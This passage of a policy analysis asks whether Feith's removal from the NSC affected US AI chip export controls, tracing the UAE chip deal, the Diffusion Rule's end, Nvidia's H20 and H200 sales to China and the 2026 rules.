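Feith's removal probably made the May 2025 chip agreement with the UAE easier to reach. There is much less evidence that it changed policy on China, since the US government tightened, loosened and again tightened export controls on China after he left.

### The UAE agreement

The main claim that the firing mattered comes from the New York Times investigation, which said the firing "turned the tide for the U.A.E." The reporters wrote that with Feith out of the way, David Sacks became a key figure in the negotiations. Emirati diplomats attended one of the meetings where Sacks argued for larger sales. The Times says Sacks joined the negotiations in late April, while the White House says May. Feith had been gone for some weeks by either date.

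In early May the American officials working on the deal received an email with a new proposal that raised the number of chips for the UAE from about 100,000 a year to 500,000, with a fifth going to G42. G42's annual share alone would have equalled the highest national cap that the AI Diffusion Rule offered the UAE for the whole period to 2027. In return, the administration said, the Emiratis would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on American industry over a decade.

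Several top officials tried to block the proposal or toughen it. They had hoped the UAE would guarantee at the outset that it would cancel military exercises with China or stop sharing technology with Chinese companies. Sacks argued that further demands could sink the deal and that the two sides could settle security issues later. Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, told senior officials that it was vital to finish the deal before Trump's trip to the region, according to two people familiar with the matter. Trump announced the agreement in Abu Dhabi in mid-May. It left out a chip factory that the Emiratis had asked the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to build in the UAE.

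The White House told the Times that Sacks had no financial interest in the deal, and that Witkoff was "briefed" on the chip talks but did not participate. Witkoff's role was sensitive because his family and Trump's had founded World Liberty Financial. Two weeks before the chip agreement, Witkoff's son announced that an investment firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon would use World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion transaction. The Times found no evidence that either side had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, and the White House said the transaction was unrelated to government business.

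It is hard to say how much of this depended on Feith's absence. The Times quotes nobody who says he would have stopped the deal, and it reports that other officials made much the same case in May and lost. But those officials no longer had Feith, whose office would normally have drafted the options and who had a rival plan ready. Trump also had his own reasons to want an agreement, including the Emirati promise of $1.4 trillion in investment and his wish for deals to announce on a foreign trip. Waltz left on 1 May, at about the time the larger proposal arrived, so Feith would have had to argue against it without the boss who had hired him. He might have won tougher terms, but he seems unlikely to have prevented a deal.

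### The end of the Diffusion Rule

BIS announced on 13 May, just before Trump's visit to the Gulf, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American export law.

Feith's dismissal is a poor explanation for this decision. The rule had opponents in industry, among Republicans and abroad, and Feith himself did not defend it. His absence may have mattered more afterward, because the promised replacement did not appear for a long time. BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). For 18 months, companies were unsure which parts still applied. Feith's "America First" plan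 could have been a starting point for a replacement, though a depleted BIS would still have had to write the new rule.

### How many chips reached G42

Chips were slow to reach the UAE after the agreement. The Biden-era licence requirement for the country still applied, and approvals were slow, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. The department reportedly acted only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges, and it attached security and reporting conditions. The State Department hinted at continuing concerns, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about Emirati links with China. By July 2026 G42 had received only a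 "first batch", of unknown size.

Resistance to the sales continued after Feith's dismissal. G42 waited another seven months for a licence, not far short of the year in his plan. The licence covered about a third of the annual amount the company would have received under the May proposal.

The larger change came on 14 July 2026, when the Commerce Department moved the UAE into the same export category as long-standing NATO allies. This let G42 buy advanced chips without the earlier licences and their conditions. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on China, although Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company. It wrote that the administration probably wanted to revive stalled investments and reward the UAE for its support in the war with Iran, and suggested that the Trump family's financial ties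 to Tahnoon might also have helped.

By then Feith had been gone for 15 months. Sacks had also left to join the president's council of science advisers, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The war is a much more immediate cause of the July decision than Feith's firing.

### The H20 and the H200

On China, the timing at first seems to suggest that Feith's removal mattered. Officials had been working for months on restricting Nvidia's H20 chip and could have acted in the week of 7 April. Feng and Allyn (2025), citing two anonymous sources, reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the White House instead put the plan on hold after Jensen Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. The dinner was on Friday 4 April, a day or two after Feith lost his job.

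One of the sources said the White House changed course after Nvidia promised to invest in American AI data centres. Another person blamed earlier delays partly on a staff shortage at BIS. Neither explanation involves Feith. The plan must have taken shape while he ran the technology office, but no one has reported what part he played.

The hold ended before April was over, when the government ordered Nvidia to stop exporting the H20 to China. Feith later described the order to the Senate as a move "in the right direction". In the middle of the month Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, was still promising "strict and simple export controls", according to The Washington Times (2025). If removing Feith was meant to soften policy on China, it failed within weeks. California Insider's *White House Adviser Defends Nvidia Chip Sales to China Amid Bipartisan Skepticism*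 notes that the order came while Washington and Beijing were raising tariffs on each other, which probably better explains its timing.

The government had stopped these exports in April on security grounds, but it reversed that decision in July. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and within days Nvidia said officials had assured it that it would get licences to sell the H20 to China again. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of such chips in China.

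In December Trump went further and approved sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. It is older than the Blackwell line, which stayed off limits, but Feith told the Senate that China could make nothing comparable at scale. The licensing rule that followed in January 2026 was fairly strict. BIS required an independent laboratory to test each shipment before it left the United States. Buyers had to screen out unauthorised remote users, and exporters had to list remote users from China and several other countries. The chips would travel from Taiwan to China through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The tariff order and the licensing rule appear to cover the same chips, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump Administration New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements for Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

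China had received no H200s by April 2026. Feith thought Beijing might be as responsible for this as American restrictions were, because some Chinese officials may have wanted their companies to depend on Huawei. He suggested that others may have been holding out for Blackwells or already getting better chips by other routes.

### The tighter rules of 2026

In 2026 the administration began to close some of the gaps that worried Feith. The BIS guidance of 31 May on Chinese-owned companies abroad was the smaller step. It confirmed a licence requirement that had been in force since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). BIS (2026) also told genuine data centre operators that, until further notice, they could keep using chips they already had.

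The rule that took effect on 19 November was much broader. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed, or very roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100s. The control applies worldwide, so it should limit what data centres in the UAE can offer Chinese customers. The July rule had removed the licence conditions that previously did this. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

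The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It makes it harder for chip designers based in certain countries, or with parent companies there, to have advanced chips made by foreign factories. Feith had complained to the Senate in June about both remote access and Chinese orders to factories such as TSMC. No source says his testimony influenced the rule, but the government adopted part of what he wanted while he worked at a think tank.

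A scandal over Nvidia's sales is a more likely trigger. Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump then suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, ABC News reported. The president's own remark is unusually direct evidence about motive.

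### Trade, Nvidia and a smaller NSC

Trump's bargaining with China explains more of the export-control record than Feith's removal does. In 2025 the Commerce Department introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a firm on the Entity List. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened to retaliate. China's control of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and much military equipment, made such threats serious. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Trump was using export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

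Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden, said in Covington's *China stands to close gap in tech race with relaxed US controls* (2026) that he expected no significant changes to the controls in 2026 because of Trump's deal with Xi Jinping. He was wrong about November, so the deal did not completely rule out new controls.

Trade talks had also held up controls when Feith and other hawks were in office. Feith recalled that many of the first-term proposals against China waited "until something shifted in the trade talks". When Covid made Trump angrier with Beijing in 2020, he had more than three years of prepared proposals to choose from. Losing Feith may therefore have meant fewer prepared proposals, an effect that would be hard to see from outside and slower than the sudden turn the Times described.

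Nvidia's Huang had also bypassed the bureaucracy and was dealing directly with Trump, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* says Nvidia went from the chief target of American technology controls to their "chief influencer", at least for a time. A senior director whose power came from preparing papers for other officials would have had little protection against such lobbying.

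The NSC was also shrinking. Marco Rubio replaced Waltz as acting national security adviser while remaining secretary of state, and about three weeks later the White House cut the staff heavily. One model for the cuts came from Robert O'Brien, Trump's last national security adviser in his first term, who wanted 60 policy staff, compared with about 110 by his count at the end of that term. A former NSC official told Bowman and Ordoñez (2025) that O'Brien's article helped to prompt the cuts. The cuts came too late to explain the UAE agreement, but they left fewer people to argue against the H20 reversal in July.

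Feith might not have lasted until the July reversal anyway. Waltz, his deputy Alex Wong and the senior directors for Europe and the Middle East had all left by late July. Ivan Kanapathy, another of Loomer's targets, still ran the Asia office, so a Waltz appointee could keep his job. Kanapathy's presence did not prevent the reversal, although chips were not his main job.

A commentary on Magzter treated the April firings as a sign that traditional China hawks were already losing influence. That fits the evidence better than the idea that Feith's dismissal caused everything that followed. The UAE talks may be an exception, because Feith had a specific plan and the other side had a deadline.

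### Who took over his office?

No public source names a successor to Feith. The Institute for Global Affairs' list of senior NSC staff, last updated on 21 July 2025, names Adam Jones as Brian Walsh's replacement in the intelligence job and includes new directors for Europe and the Middle East, but it has no senior director for technology. Alexei Bulazel ran the separate cyber policy office. The White House may have filled Feith's post quietly, merged it with another or left it empty.

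Two later arrivals did related work. Renshaw and Slattery (2025) reported in *White House taps mining expert to head national security office* that David Copley, a former mining executive, became a senior director responsible for international economics, with a focus on supply chains and critical minerals. Landon Heid, Trump's nominee to oversee export controls at BIS, was on the NSC staff by September 2025, when Trump withdrew his nomination. Freifeld, who reported the withdrawal for Reuters, did not give Heid's NSC title or describe him as Feith's successor.

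### Feith's verdict

In the interview that The Wire China published on 25 January 2026, Bob Davis asked Feith whether he had lost his job because his work could have affected a cryptocurrency deal. "We don't know, but that's not my belief," Feith replied. He has not offered his own explanation for his dismissal. He said he would have preferred to stay, but that the president should have the team he wants. He did not claim that policy would have gone differently if he had stayed.

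He was more forthright about the policy, calling the decision to sell H200s "a big mistake" that would help China's AI companies and its military. He said the administration's reversals gave away one of America's most important advantages. He attributed the change mainly to Trump, who cared most about trade, tariffs, fentanyl and his relationship with Xi, and to caution after the dispute over rare earths. He gave the administration some credit for the conditions on H200 sales, and said it would take time to see how much computing power reached China.
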